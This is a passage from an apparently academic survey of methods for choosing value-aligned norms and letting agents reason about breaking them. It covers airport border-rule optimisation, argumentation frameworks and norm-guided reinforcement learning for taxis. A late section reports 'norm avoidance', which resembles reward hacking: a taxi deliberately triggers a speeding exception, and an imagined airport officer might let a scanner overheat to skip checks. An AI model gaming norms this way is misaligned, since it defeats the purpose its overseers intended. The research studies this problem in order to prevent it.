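Here $\Xi_j$ is tier *j* and $|\Xi_j|$ is the number of norms in it. At the airport each duty has a weight of 1, and free crossing has a weight of 1 + 6 = 7. The program therefore solves

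$$\max\ \left(7x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+x_6+x_7\right)$$

under the usual soundness constraints. Even all six duties together would score only 6, so the solution is again free crossing alone.

By the equivalence theorem, the solver's best norm system is always the most preferred sound norm system under anti-lex-cel, or tied with it. Of two norm systems, the preferred one has at least one more norm in the highest tier where their numbers of norms differ. That extra norm outweighs all the norms in lower tiers combined by at least 1, so the preferred system also has the greater total weight.

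Free movement has a weight of 7 because that is the smallest whole number greater than the combined weight of the six safety duties. The weight does not mean that free movement is seven times as important as safety. If someone proposed ten more safety duties, the weight would rise to 17, even though the society's values had not changed.

These weights can become very large. Expanding the formula gives

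$$w_i=\prod_{j>i}\left(|\Xi_j|+1\right)$$

With ten tiers of 100 norms each, a norm in the top tier has a weight of 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. Standard solvers work with about 16 significant digits, so they could lose the lowest tiers to rounding. Even four strictly ranked values can produce up to 15 tiers, because a norm can promote several values and each combination can form its own tier. A designer can avoid this rounding problem by solving one tier at a time, finding the largest possible number of top-tier norms and fixing that number as a constraint before moving on to the next tier.

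### When safety comes first, or neither value does

If the society puts safety first, the six duties form the top tier and free crossing drops to the bottom. Free crossing now has a weight of 1 and each duty has a weight of 2:

$$\max\ \left(x_1+2(x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+x_6+x_7)\right)$$

Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions. Both contain the security check and the form for all, one with the identity card and the other with the passport. But their constraints allow four others that score equally well. A sound norm system can include the security check, only one of the two documents, and only one of the three form norms. It can therefore hold at most three duties, with a score of 6, and 2 × 3 = 6 systems reach that score.

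Two of the six systems require only foreigners to fill in the customs form, and another two require only locals to. A solver that returns a single answer could return any of these, so the authority might impose a form on foreigners alone without anyone having decided to treat them differently. The systems tie because the program counts a duty for everyone and a duty for some passengers as one norm each. Free movement, the second-ranked value, doesn't favour the narrower duties either, because the method records what a norm promotes but not what it demotes.

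Equality also has no influence, because nobody put it on the list of values. Suppose the regulator adds it in last place and records that the four duties for all passengers promote it. Those duties then form a tier above the two narrower forms, and only the two solutions that the paper reports remain. Equality can decide the outcome from last place because the higher values leave a tie. A regulator can look for such omissions by having the solver list all the best solutions and checking whether the differences between them matter to anyone.

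If the society ranks safety and free movement equally, all seven norms fall into one tier with a weight of 1, and the program chooses the largest sound norm system. Free crossing scores 1 and three duties score 3, so the same six systems win. A society that cares equally about both values therefore gets the same border rules as one that puts safety first, only because the list contains more safety norms.

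The new method was supposed to remove this bias, but it returns whenever values tie. The bias also makes the result depend on how people word their proposals. If someone replaced free crossing with four separate permissions, one for each gate, the permissions would score 4 and the border would open.

### Dominant set selection

*On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) extends the procedure from norms to any choice of a set of things with ranked features. In one example, a head teacher decides which students to admit. The students have features, such as coming from a poor neighbourhood, and the school's admission policy ranks those features. Some sets of students are not feasible because they would exceed the budget or miss a quota. In the border example, the norms correspond to the students and the values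 to their features, and a set is feasible if it is sound.

The general version also corrects a flaw in the first step of the 2020 method. Suppose all the border duties promote both safety and orderliness, and the society ranks safety first, free movement second and orderliness third. In the 2020 version, safety places the set of duties above free crossing and orderliness places it below, so the definition ranks them as equal. The 2021 version skips the sets and counts how many values each norm promotes at each level of the ranking. A duty gets (1, 0, 1) and free crossing gets (0, 1, 0), so the duties correctly come first.

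Anti-lex-cel also gets a firmer foundation. The two axioms of 2020 do not single it out. A method that compared norm systems only by their best norm and ignored all the others would satisfy them too. In 2021 Serramia and colleagues give four axioms and prove that anti-lex-cel is the only method that satisfies them all:

- **Simple dominance.** If one norm is preferred to another, the set containing only the first is preferred to the set containing only the second.
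- **Neutrality.** The names of the norms make no difference.
- **Size monotonicity.** If one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better than the other.
- **Independence of the worst elements.** If one set is strictly better than another, adding norms to the worse set cannot change this, provided that every added norm is less preferred than every norm in the better set.

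The last axiom gives higher values strict priority. Without it, other methods are possible, such as ranking all sets of two or more norms by size alone. Someone who doubts that free crossing should outweigh any number of safety duties will therefore also doubt this axiom, and the uniqueness proof is no separate reason to accept it.

A smaller airport example in the same paper shows how the method handles compromises. It has four candidate norms: a permission to cross the border, a ban on scanning baggage, a duty to show a passport and a duty to scan baggage. The first promotes free movement of people, the second promotes free movement of goods, and the other two promote safety. The permission to cross excludes the duty to show a passport, and the ban on scanning excludes the duty to scan.

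| Ranking of values | Best norm systems |
|---|---|
| Free movement first | Free crossing and no baggage scans |
| Safety first | Passports and baggage scans |
| Equal | Either of the above, free crossing with baggage scans, or passports without baggage scans |

An obvious compromise is to let people cross freely but scan their bags, roughly as on flights within Europe's Schengen area. Yet the method selects this compromise only if the values tie exactly, and even then as one of four options. A society that slightly prefers free movement has to ban baggage scans. The regulator could remove the ban from the list of candidates, and *Value-aligned AI* assumes that each candidate is acceptable on its own. But the regulator would then have to settle the hardest question before using the method.

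### Should one norm outweigh any number of others?

In his thesis, Serramia Amoros argues that a single excellent norm should be preferred to any number of mediocre ones. He objects that adding utilities favours quantity over quality.

There are good reasons to give higher-ranked values strict priority. A regulator who has only a ranking has no basis for saying how many inspections make up for one passport lane, and strict priority means they don't have to invent a number. It also prevents a campaign group from overriding the top value in a public consultation by submitting hundreds of proposals that serve a lower one. Some values do seem to have this kind of priority, as most people would refuse to let border officers beat passengers, however much this shortened the queue.

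But a ranking does not by itself imply strict priority. A society can care more about free movement than about safety and still think that a large gain in safety is worth a small delay. The ranking doesn't specify how large the gain must be, whereas under strict priority no gain is large enough. In the example of the busy officers, strict priority means that the extra lane outweighs the three inspections, and it would also outweigh 300. Many people who rank free movement first would still want someone to check that the alarms work.

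Recording only whether a norm promotes a value, and not how much, makes this worse. A lane that saves each passenger ten seconds counts as much as one that saves an hour, and either outweighs every inspection. Adding utilities at least lets the regulator give the ten-second lane a lower rate.

Strict priority also doesn't solve the problem of mediocre norms within each tier, because the method still counts norms there. Suppose safety comes first, and the airport has enough staff either to hand out three kinds of safety leaflet or to check passports and screen baggage. If each task has its own norm and all five norms promote safety, the method chooses the leaflets because they account for three norms and the checks for only two.

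The order of the values may also be too unstable to determine the norms by itself. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that how much a value matters in deciding how to act can vary with the context. Travellers may put free movement first on an ordinary day and safety first during an epidemic. The regulator could rank the values separately for each situation, but would have to foresee the situations. With strict priority, a mistake about the order of the top two values also has serious consequences. In the four-norm airport, it replaces both norms with their opposites.

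Serramia and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection in the 2021 paper. Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have long debated whether a good result on one criterion may compensate for a bad result on another. Serramia and colleagues hold that it may not, but add that whether ruling out compensation suits a decision depends strongly on the context. Their examples of suitable cases include prizes, scholarships, admissions and committees, where the aim is to find the best candidates. Border rules fit this description less well because the same passengers have to put up with every duty the authority adopts, so the effects combine. The paper leaves methods that allow compensation to future work.

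The paper notes that, besides demotion and degrees of promotion, the method cannot represent features that a set has but its members do not, such as gender balance on a committee. Equality can be such a feature. A form for foreigners and an equally slow baggage check for locals each single out one group, but together they may burden everyone equally. The method cannot represent this equality because it evaluates each norm separately before comparing sets.

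In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues nevertheless recommend rankings over utilities, partly because utilities can be arbitrary. That complaint is fair, but it also applies to strict priority, because the weight of 7 for free crossing depends on how many safety duties people happened to propose. A regulator who finds both approaches too crude could compare a few concrete packages instead. If someone prefers the extra lane to any two of the inspections but not to all three, the lane is worth between two and three inspections to them, and they have not had to put a number on free movement.

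Serramia Amoros keeps both methods in his thesis. He offers utilities to decision makers who can measure how norms affect values, and rankings to those who can't. He also extends lex-cel to labels that express several degrees of promotion and demotion. With these labels, the regulator could distinguish the lane that saves an hour from the one that saves ten seconds. But the extension still uses anti-lex-cel to compare sets of norms, so a norm in a higher tier still outweighs any number of norms below it.

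## Following or breaking a norm while acting

Once an authority has chosen its norms, agents have to act on them, sometimes in situations the authority never considered. Suppose the airport has adopted the norm that all passengers must register their passport before crossing the border, and a robot officer enforces it at the gate. A man collapses just beyond the gate, and the only doctor nearby is a passenger at the back of the queue who has not registered. The norm requires the officer to keep her out, but the authority adopted it for safety, and the man may die without her help.

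### Why an agent might need the values behind its norms

Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents in an open world should be able to handle such cases by reasoning about the values their norms serve. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Norms store the results of earlier thinking. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that wise people think hard about a moral question once and then keep the answer in a simple form for similar occasions.
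2. In an open world, situations will arise that nobody had in mind when writing the norm. Listing exceptions does not solve this, because someone can always think of another one.
3. In some of these situations, following the norm harms the value it exists to serve, or a more important one.
4. The usual ways of securing compliance make matters worse. Regimentation makes the right action impossible, and the threat of a sanction makes it less attractive.
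5. To recognise such a situation, an agent has to work out what to do without relying on the norm. Values give it a way to do so, because they are the reason for having the norm.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The last is more open to challenge, because the officer could call a human supervisor instead of deciding for itself. That would work at a staffed airport but not in a car that has only a second to react. Bench-Capon and Modgil present reasoning about values as only one way to give agents this ability, and they expect complete systems to combine it with other methods.

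A more serious difficulty is that reasoning about values also needs a model of the situation. If the designer never modelled medical emergencies, the officer cannot work out that letting the doctor through might save a life. As a partial answer, Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, suggests that an agent can also accept arguments from others. The doctor can tell the officer that the man will die without her, and the officer can weigh this argument even though its own model could not have produced it. It then has to decide whether to believe her, since a smuggler could tell the same story.

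### Labelling steps with values

To reason in this way, an agent needs a model that connects actions to values. Bench-Capon and Modgil use an action-based alternating transition system with values. It has these parts:

- a set of states *Q*, with a starting state and a list of the basic facts that hold in each state
- a set of agents, each with its own actions, and a rule for when each action is possible
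- joint actions, which combine one action from every agent at the same moment, whether or not the agents mean to cooperate
- a transition function $\tau(q,j)$, which gives the state that follows when the agents perform joint action *j* in state *q*
- a set of values *V* and a function that labels each step between two states as promoting a value (+), demoting it (−) or leaving it unchanged (=):

$$\delta: Q\times Q\times V\rightarrow\{+,-,=\}$$

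In the gate example, the label "safety" is too broad, so the designer might split it into life and border security. If the officer opens the gate and the doctor walks through, the transition to the next state promotes life and demotes border security. If the officer opens the gate but the doctor hesitates, the man gets no help. The model uses joint actions because an agent rarely controls the outcome alone.

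Each label supplies an argument for taking part in a step that promotes a value, or against taking part in one that demotes a value. Some arguments depend on the move after this one, for example when an action only makes it possible to promote a value later. Other arguments are objections that the facts are wrong, that the action will not have the expected result or that the label is mistaken. The agent first builds the model, then settles what to believe about the current state and the other agents' likely actions, and finally weighs the arguments.

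For the weighing, Bench-Capon and Modgil use a value-based argumentation framework. In the taxi case with the nearby car park, an argument fell to any accepted argument that attacked it. Here the success of an attack also depends on the audience, which means an ordering of the values. The term comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether people accept an argument depends partly on who they are. Write val(*A*) for the value that argument *A* appeals to. Then

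$$B \text{ defeats } A \quad\text{only if}\quad B \text{ attacks } A \text{ and } \mathrm{val}(B) \text{ ranks at least as high as } \mathrm{val}(A)$$

An attack therefore fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher. The officer has two arguments that attack each other:

- *A*: let the doctor through, because this promotes life.
- *B*: keep her out, because letting her through demotes border security.

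For an audience that puts life first, *B*'s attack on *A* fails and *A*'s attack on *B* succeeds, so the officer opens the gate. For an audience that puts border security first, the officer keeps her out. If the two values tie, both attacks succeed and the ordering does not determine what the officer does. Without ties, each audience has exactly one set of acceptable arguments, provided that no arguments appealing to the same value attack one another in a circle.

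The method compares values in pairs and ignores how strongly a step affects them. When a step affects several values, the method uses only the highest-ranked one. A tiny risk to life would therefore outweigh a huge breach of security, much as a single top-tier norm outweighed any number of lower ones under anti-lex-cel. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave degrees of promotion to future work.

### Driving round an obstacle

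Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A car comes up behind an obstacle in its lane. The model describes the situation with four digits:

- The obstacle is absent (0), slow-moving (1) or stationary (2).
- There is no oncoming car (0), or there is one that can stop safely (1) or cannot (2).
- The agent's own car can stop safely (0) or cannot (1).
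- There has been no collision (0), or there has been one (1, with a note of who hit what).

In state 2100, the obstacle is stationary, an oncoming car and the agent could each stop, and nobody has crashed. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are each driver's progress, each driver's safety and pedestrians' safety.

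| Agent's action | Oncoming driver's action | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | Agent's progress and safety |
| Stop | Any | Agent's progress |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Change lane | Stop | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Change lane | Change lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Change lane | Mount the pavement | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |
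| Mount the pavement | Any | Perhaps pedestrians' safety |

In both of the first two rows, complying with the norm demotes at least one of the values it serves, which gives the agent a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane preserves the agent's progress if the oncoming driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if that driver carries on. An agent that puts safety first therefore stops and waits, while one that puts its own progress first changes lane and hopes the other driver is more careful.

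The agent can also estimate the risk. Suppose a short wait costs 1 point and a head-on collision costs 10,000, and let *p* be the chance that the oncoming driver fails to stop. A driver who ignores the other's delay gains by changing lane only if 10,000*p* is less than 1, so *p* has to be below one in 10,000. A driver who counts the other's delay equally never gains, because changing lane then costs

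$$(1-p)\cdot 1+10{,}000\,p$$

which is more than 1 whenever there is any risk at all. Even if the other driver stops, the manoeuvre only moves the delay from one car to the other.

If there is no oncoming car, the state is 2000, and the agent should instead break the norm by changing lane, which demotes no value. Stopping would still demote the agent's progress, and mounting the pavement might still injure someone, however unlikely it is that anyone is walking there. The same reasoning could help the officer at the gate choose how to break the registration norm. The officer could let the doctor through but keep her passport at the desk, which would help the man just as quickly and demote border security less.

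The case with no oncoming car is easy because changing lane is best under every ordering of the values. The ordering matters only when another car is coming, and most drivers would then obey the norm. Real traffic rules also tend to make exceptions for obstacles. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately treat any departure from the main rule as a violation, whether or not the law makes an exception, in their shorter 2016 paper *When and How to Violate Norms*. The example therefore shows how the method works, but not that it gives good answers when values really conflict.

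### Which orderings are acceptable

An agent that puts its own progress above everyone's safety follows the method correctly, so the method needs a limit on how agents may order their values. The 2016 paper uses a test from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, under which an agent must not rank its own lesser values above more important values of other people. Progress matters less than safety, so the reckless driver fails this test. Equality before the law also requires that, if life ranks first, it should not matter whose life is at stake.

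Bench-Capon develops the test using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from basic needs, such as food, to self-fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic need before someone else's more basic one, and altruistic if it puts that person's need first. It is sacrificial if it gives up a more basic need of its own for someone else's less basic one. An acceptable agent must not be selfish, but ethics does not require it to be sacrificial.

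The result still depends on how the designer labels the steps. In Aesop's fable, an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant refuses to feed her. If refusing promotes only the ant's pleasure in feasting on its surplus, the ant ranks its own pleasure above another's life and fails the test. But Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that refusing could also promote justice, because a society that always feeds idlers may soon have nobody working. With that label, the refusal becomes defensible. The officer who turns away the doctor could also appeal to justice, since all the other passengers had to queue. Agents can argue about the labels too, which at least lets others see when a label is being used to justify an action.

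More than one ordering of values can be morally acceptable. In another version of the story, the ant hires the grasshopper to sing, and then the harvest fails. The ant can pay her and starve, or break its promise and let her starve. Bench-Capon and Modgil think that either choice is justifiable, but that refusing to pay when there is plenty of food is not. Morality may therefore determine only part of the ordering. They add that some diversity among agents may be useful because it could lead agents to take on different social roles.

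### What happens to predictability

Norms also let agents predict one another. If every car keeps left, a driver can enter a blind bend without working out what the oncoming driver values. Allowing agents to break norms seems to make them harder to predict. Suppose vans are parked on both sides of a narrow road, and two cars approach from opposite directions. If both drivers decide it is a good time to leave their lanes, they may collide.

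Bench-Capon agrees that agents need shared norms to coordinate and to recognise and punish misconduct. He replies that agents were never completely predictable. Wherever agents can disobey, some will, for selfish or ethical reasons, and a prudent driver already knows that an oncoming car may be on the wrong side for a good reason. An agent should therefore treat "the other driver will keep left" as a presumption that carries some risk. The risk is greater when the other driver has more to gain from a violation and is less likely to be punished.

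The reply shows that agents must be ready for violations anyway, but it does not show that allowing violations has no effect on how many occur. To predict a value-based agent exactly, others would also need to know how it orders its values, which Bench-Capon calls a very difficult problem. A shared, public ordering would help, but it would lose the diversity that he and Modgil welcome. Bench-Capon also accepts that following rules is quite adequate in the small, closed systems that suit regimentation.

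An agent that breaks a norm also owes others an explanation. Bench-Capon observes that "I obeyed my rules" is a poor excuse for a driver who hit a pedestrian rather than swerve across the centre line. A value-based agent can state which arguments it accepted and which value it put first, so others can judge its priorities as well as the result. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* similarly holds that an agent must justify a deviation, and draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to divide the justification into objective, subjective and practical claims.

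### Jiminy: stakeholders that argue

So far the agent has had one ordering of values, but several parties may have a legitimate say in what it does. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2018) presents a moral adviser for this situation. In its example, the stakeholders in a smart home are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

The people concerned cannot meet every time the agent has to act, so a set of rules called an avatar represents each of them. Each avatar applies its rules to the observed facts to produce arguments. The program records which arguments conflict and works out which ones stand, and these determine what the agent may do. If a passenger's passport will not scan at the airport, for example, the border agency's avatar might produce an argument for holding her, and the airport operator's avatar might produce one for letting her catch her connecting flight. *What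 if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz's thesis, describes three stages for resolving such a conflict.

1. **Compare the arguments.** Jiminy examines how the existing arguments bear on one another. If the police avatar argues that the scanner has been faulty all morning, this may defeat the argument for holding her.
2. **Combine the rules.** If the conflict remains, Jiminy pools the stakeholders' rules, which may produce an argument that nobody could have made alone. The agency has a rule that a recent manual check can replace a scan, and the airline has a rule that a completed check-in counts as a manual check. Together they allow her to pass.
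3. **Rank the stakeholders.** Only if both earlier stages fail does Jiminy apply rules about whose view prevails in the context. For example, the border agency might prevail on identity and the operator on queues.

This order lets the stakeholders try to settle the matter by argument before rank decides it. However, the final stage ranks parties instead of values, so the agency would win because of its rank even when its argument served a minor value.

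Alcaraz identifies several practical problems. The agent has to do heavy reasoning while it acts. It also has to store the avatars, so anyone who gains access to it can read or alter the stakeholders' rules. A manufacturer may therefore withhold its more sensitive arguments. Because Jiminy approves actions before the agent takes them, it can approve one that looks harmless but later makes a violation unavoidable.

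If a designer settles conflicts between norms in advance, the agent does not have to reason about them during operation. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes a method that decides before deployment which norms to keep, change or remove. The agent can then use its resources for its own tasks. But this brings back the original difficulty, because the designer can only settle the conflicts they foresee.

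### Learning to expect violations

Reinforcement learning offers a way to take later consequences into account. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns which actions pay off. In a common method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as it can. After each step to a new situation *s′*, it corrects the estimate:

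$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

*R* is the reward it has just received, α sets how quickly it learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Neufeld and colleagues first added norms to such an agent with a separate program, the normative supervisor. The supervisor, described in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), translates the norms and facts about the agent's surroundings into defeasible rules. A theorem prover draws conclusions from these rules, and the supervisor removes any action that does not comply. The supervisor has the same weakness as Jiminy. A taxi could legally enter a street from which every exit breaks a norm, and the supervisor would detect this only once the taxi was there.

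In norm-guided reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues instead give the agent a second estimate. Alongside the expected reward, $Q_R$, it learns the expected violations, $Q_V$, from a signal of −1 for each violation. Entering the street then gets a bad $Q_V$ because of what will happen at the other end. To choose an action, the agent first keeps those whose $Q_V$ reaches a threshold *C*, and then picks the most rewarding:

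$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\,Q_R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_V(s,a)\ge C$$

If no action reaches the threshold, the agent picks from the actions with the fewest expected violations. This fills a gap in Sileno and Zurek's formula, which needed extra rules when no acceptable action remained.

In an example from Alcaraz, a taxi customer is waiting on a city road with a 50 km/h speed limit, and there is a parking space nearby, so the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road.

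| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations ($Q_V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0, only the two slower speeds remain, and the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. With a threshold of −1, all four actions remain, and the taxi stops on the road.

Alcaraz advises against the simpler design of subtracting a penalty for each violation from the reward, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. With a penalty of 30 points, for example, stopping on the road would still score 70 and beat the best lawful option. Keeping violations separate from the reward does not by itself distinguish serious violations from trivial ones, so running a red light counts the same as stopping briefly on the road. A designer can correct this by weighting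 or ranking the norms.

### A taxi trained by arguing stakeholders

In his March 2026 thesis, Alcaraz combines Jiminy's stakeholders with the norm-guided agent. He connects them through his earlier framework, in which judges evaluate what a learning agent has done. He calls the result π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a learned policy.

The avatars now argue after each action about whether each norm is in force in the situation the agent has reached, as with the taxi beside the car park, instead of arguing about what the agent may do next. The program sends the agent −1 for each norm in force that it has broken. Because the avatars judge only results, they don't need to argue about probabilities. The agent learns from experience which actions tend to lead to violations. If arguments from different stakeholders attack each other and neither prevails, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders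 decides.

After training, the agent can act without the avatars, so the company can remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' rules private. If there is an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied at the time. A human operator can also switch a norm on or off, because the agent was trained with such interventions.

Alcaraz tests two versions. The strict one keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations. The tolerant one also keeps actions within a margin δ of the best. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, −0.2 and −1 and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent picks the first. With a margin of 0.3, the tolerant agent picks the second, accepting a small risk of a violation for a better reward.

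The test world is the ten-by-ten grid mentioned earlier, with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi earns 100 points for collecting a passenger and driving to a building. It loses a point for each slow move and half a point for each fast one. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. The stakeholders are again the taxi company and the police. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, where the pickup is lawful but loses the taxi 5 points. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

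| Version of the world | Result |
|---|---|
| A: basic version | The taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77, against a lawful maximum of 79 |
| B: no time penalty before the pickup, and a bonus for collecting a passenger | It reached the lawful maximum of 140.5 |
| C: an operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | It obeyed the operator's changes |
| D: a short cut across the pavement | The strict agent avoided it; the tolerant agent, allowed one violation, took it and earned more |

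The taxi lost two points in version A because it tracks time only in blocks of five moves. It cannot detect exactly when morning turns into day, so it moves back a step instead of collecting its passenger. Evaluating the arguments should not be a bottleneck in larger worlds. Determining which arguments were accepted in a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average.

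The experiments show that an agent can learn norms whose exceptions depend on several parties' arguments. Alcaraz compares his two versions only with each other, so the results do not establish that the combination works better than its parts. The world is also tiny, and the program that supplies its facts makes no mistakes.

This kind of tolerance differs from the reasoning that Bench-Capon and Modgil have in mind because a threshold limits how often an agent breaks norms but does not require a good reason for breaking them. The tolerant taxi takes the short cut across the pavement because its threshold still allows a violation and the reward is higher. It would do the same whether it was saving a few seconds or making way for an ambulance.

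### Creating the exception

In version B, the taxi reached the maximum score in a way Alcaraz had not intended. The taxi company's avatar argues that a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening is late, and lateness can be an exception to the speed limit. Since waiting before the pickup carried no penalty, the taxi learned to wait until evening and then drive fast without committing a violation.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent formally complies with a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. He also cites an experiment by Neufeld and colleagues with a "vegan" Pac-Man that may eat ghosts only when it is next to an orange one, to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.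 At the airport, an officer that earns points for short queues could learn to let the scanner overheat, because it may skip passport scans when the scanner is down.

Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success without doing what its designer wanted. The norm-avoiding taxi differs in that it does deliver its passenger, but in an unacceptable way. Alcaraz doubts that drafting the norms more carefully would be enough to solve the problem, given how often flaws have gone unnoticed in other areas of computing.

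Alcaraz identifies two acceptable kinds of exception use that are not avoidance. In the first, something outside the agent's control triggers the exception, and the agent has no other compliant way to reach its goal. In the second, the agent triggers the exception itself while lawfully pursuing a different goal that it could not have reached otherwise. His formal definition counts an action as avoidance unless it fits both kinds. That is too strict, because a car that drives on the pavement to get round a blocked road fits only the first. His test cases count that car's behaviour as correct, so fitting either kind is evidently enough there.

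To apply this idea, the agent learns further estimates, including how likely each action is to trigger an exception. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action when another available action made the exception less likely. Alcaraz then compares three orders of priority:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then departures from norms whose exceptions the agent caused, and then maximises reward.
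- **Lex-C** adds two priorities before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to comply as fully as possible on the way.
- **Lex-O** has the same priorities as Lex-C, but excuses the agent if it caused the exception while lawfully pursuing another goal.

He tests them on six small problems, together with an agent that simply maximises reward:

| Problem and correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
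|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour: use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road blocked, detour available: take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent could use less shared energy just to gain the right to buy more: don't | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent uses less in order to share with neighbours: share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed because it is late: leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
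| Tram waits at a busy stop: wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Correct** | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

Lex ignores the detour because the agent did not block the road, so Lex does not treat using the pavement as wrong. Lex-C gives up buying energy after sharing because it treats the agent as responsible for the exception, whatever the agent's reason for sharing.

The score of six out of six is encouraging, but Alcaraz wrote both the problems and the answers. He acknowledges that someone could disagree with his answer about the neighbours, in which case Lex-C would have the perfect score. The reward-only agent is also a weak comparison, because it breaks some norms outright. An ordinary norm-guided agent would have shown more clearly how much the extra estimates add. The problems contain no chance events, and Alcaraz did not try the methods on the taxi that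 waits for evening.

Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to list the agent's goals. If serving the busy stop isn't listed, the tram has no justification for waiting and leaves the passengers there behind. If the goal is listed and the tram cannot make up the time otherwise, Lex-O should let it speed, just as it lets the agent that shared energy buy more. None of the three methods compares arriving on time with the safety of people crossing the track. An agent with value labels could make that comparison, but someone would have to supply the labels and an acceptable ordering.

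## Where the values and their ranking come from

All the methods for choosing norms start from a list of values, what each value means in the situation at hand, and how much each one matters. In the airport example, the authority already knew that its society put free movement above safety, but in practice somebody has to find this out. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe three steps: identify the values that bear on the decision, estimate how each person understands and weighs them, and combine the results. Leaving out a value in the first step can affect which norms the program chooses. When nobody had listed equality, for example, the program could impose a customs form on foreigners alone.

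### From a survey to a set of norms

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, took the meaning and weight of two values, religion and permissiveness, from the European Values Study, a survey that has run about every nine years since 1981. They used the 2017 answers from Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania to recommend norms on adoption by homosexual couples and on divorce. For each action, the candidate norms were a mutually exclusive permission and prohibition.

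Three survey questions supplied the numbers:

- **How important is religion in your life?** People who called it important counted as religious. Their share of the answers became the weight of religion, and everyone else's share became the weight of permissiveness.
- **Are homosexual couples as good parents as other couples?** Answers ran from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement).
- **Can divorce be justified?** Answers ran from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

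Two formulas convert an answer *x* to the usual scale from −1 to 1, the first for adoption and the second for divorce:

$$f(x)=-\frac{x-3}{2}\qquad g(x)=\frac{x-5.5}{4.5}$$

The religious group's converted answers serve as the judgement of each action with respect to religion, and the other group's answers serve as the judgement with respect to permissiveness. Serramia and colleagues assume that not performing an action has the opposite judgement to performing it, and they give permissions the same weight as obligations. Under the linear promotion formula, the rate of a permission then equals the judgement of the action, and a prohibition has the opposite rate.

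| | Sweden | Czech Republic | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: religion, permissiveness | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| Adoption, as judged by each value | 0.44, 0.61 | −0.09, 0.12 | −0.64, −0.58 |
| Divorce, as judged by each value | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.01, 0.32 | −0.33, −0.18 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
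| Recommendation | Permit both | Permit both | Prohibit both |

For adoption in Sweden, the calculation is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 ≈ 0.56. Here 0.44 and 0.61 are judgements, so they need not add up to 1 as the weights do. The other published scores also follow from the published weights and judgements.

Reversing the weights changes only one recommendation. Czech adoption would score −0.04 instead of 0.07, so the program would recommend a ban. In Sweden and Albania, each action is rated the same way under both values, so no choice of weights could change the result.

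Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough. Two societies can rank values the same way but mean different things by them. Sweden and the Czech Republic both rank permissiveness first, yet religion counts in favour of adoption in Sweden and slightly against it in the Czech Republic. Religion in Sweden even favours adoption more than permissiveness does in Albania.

That conclusion is plausible, but these data support it only weakly. The survey asked religious Swedes for their own opinion of homosexual parents, not for what their religion implies. A religious woman may agree with the statement because she values equality or knows such a family. The problem is clearest in the Albanian figures, where a judgement of −0.58 on adoption is strange as a meaning of "permissiveness" but makes sense as the opinion of Albanians who happen not to be religious. Serramia and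 colleagues do say they chose the values and assumptions only to illustrate the method.

### Why the values cancel out

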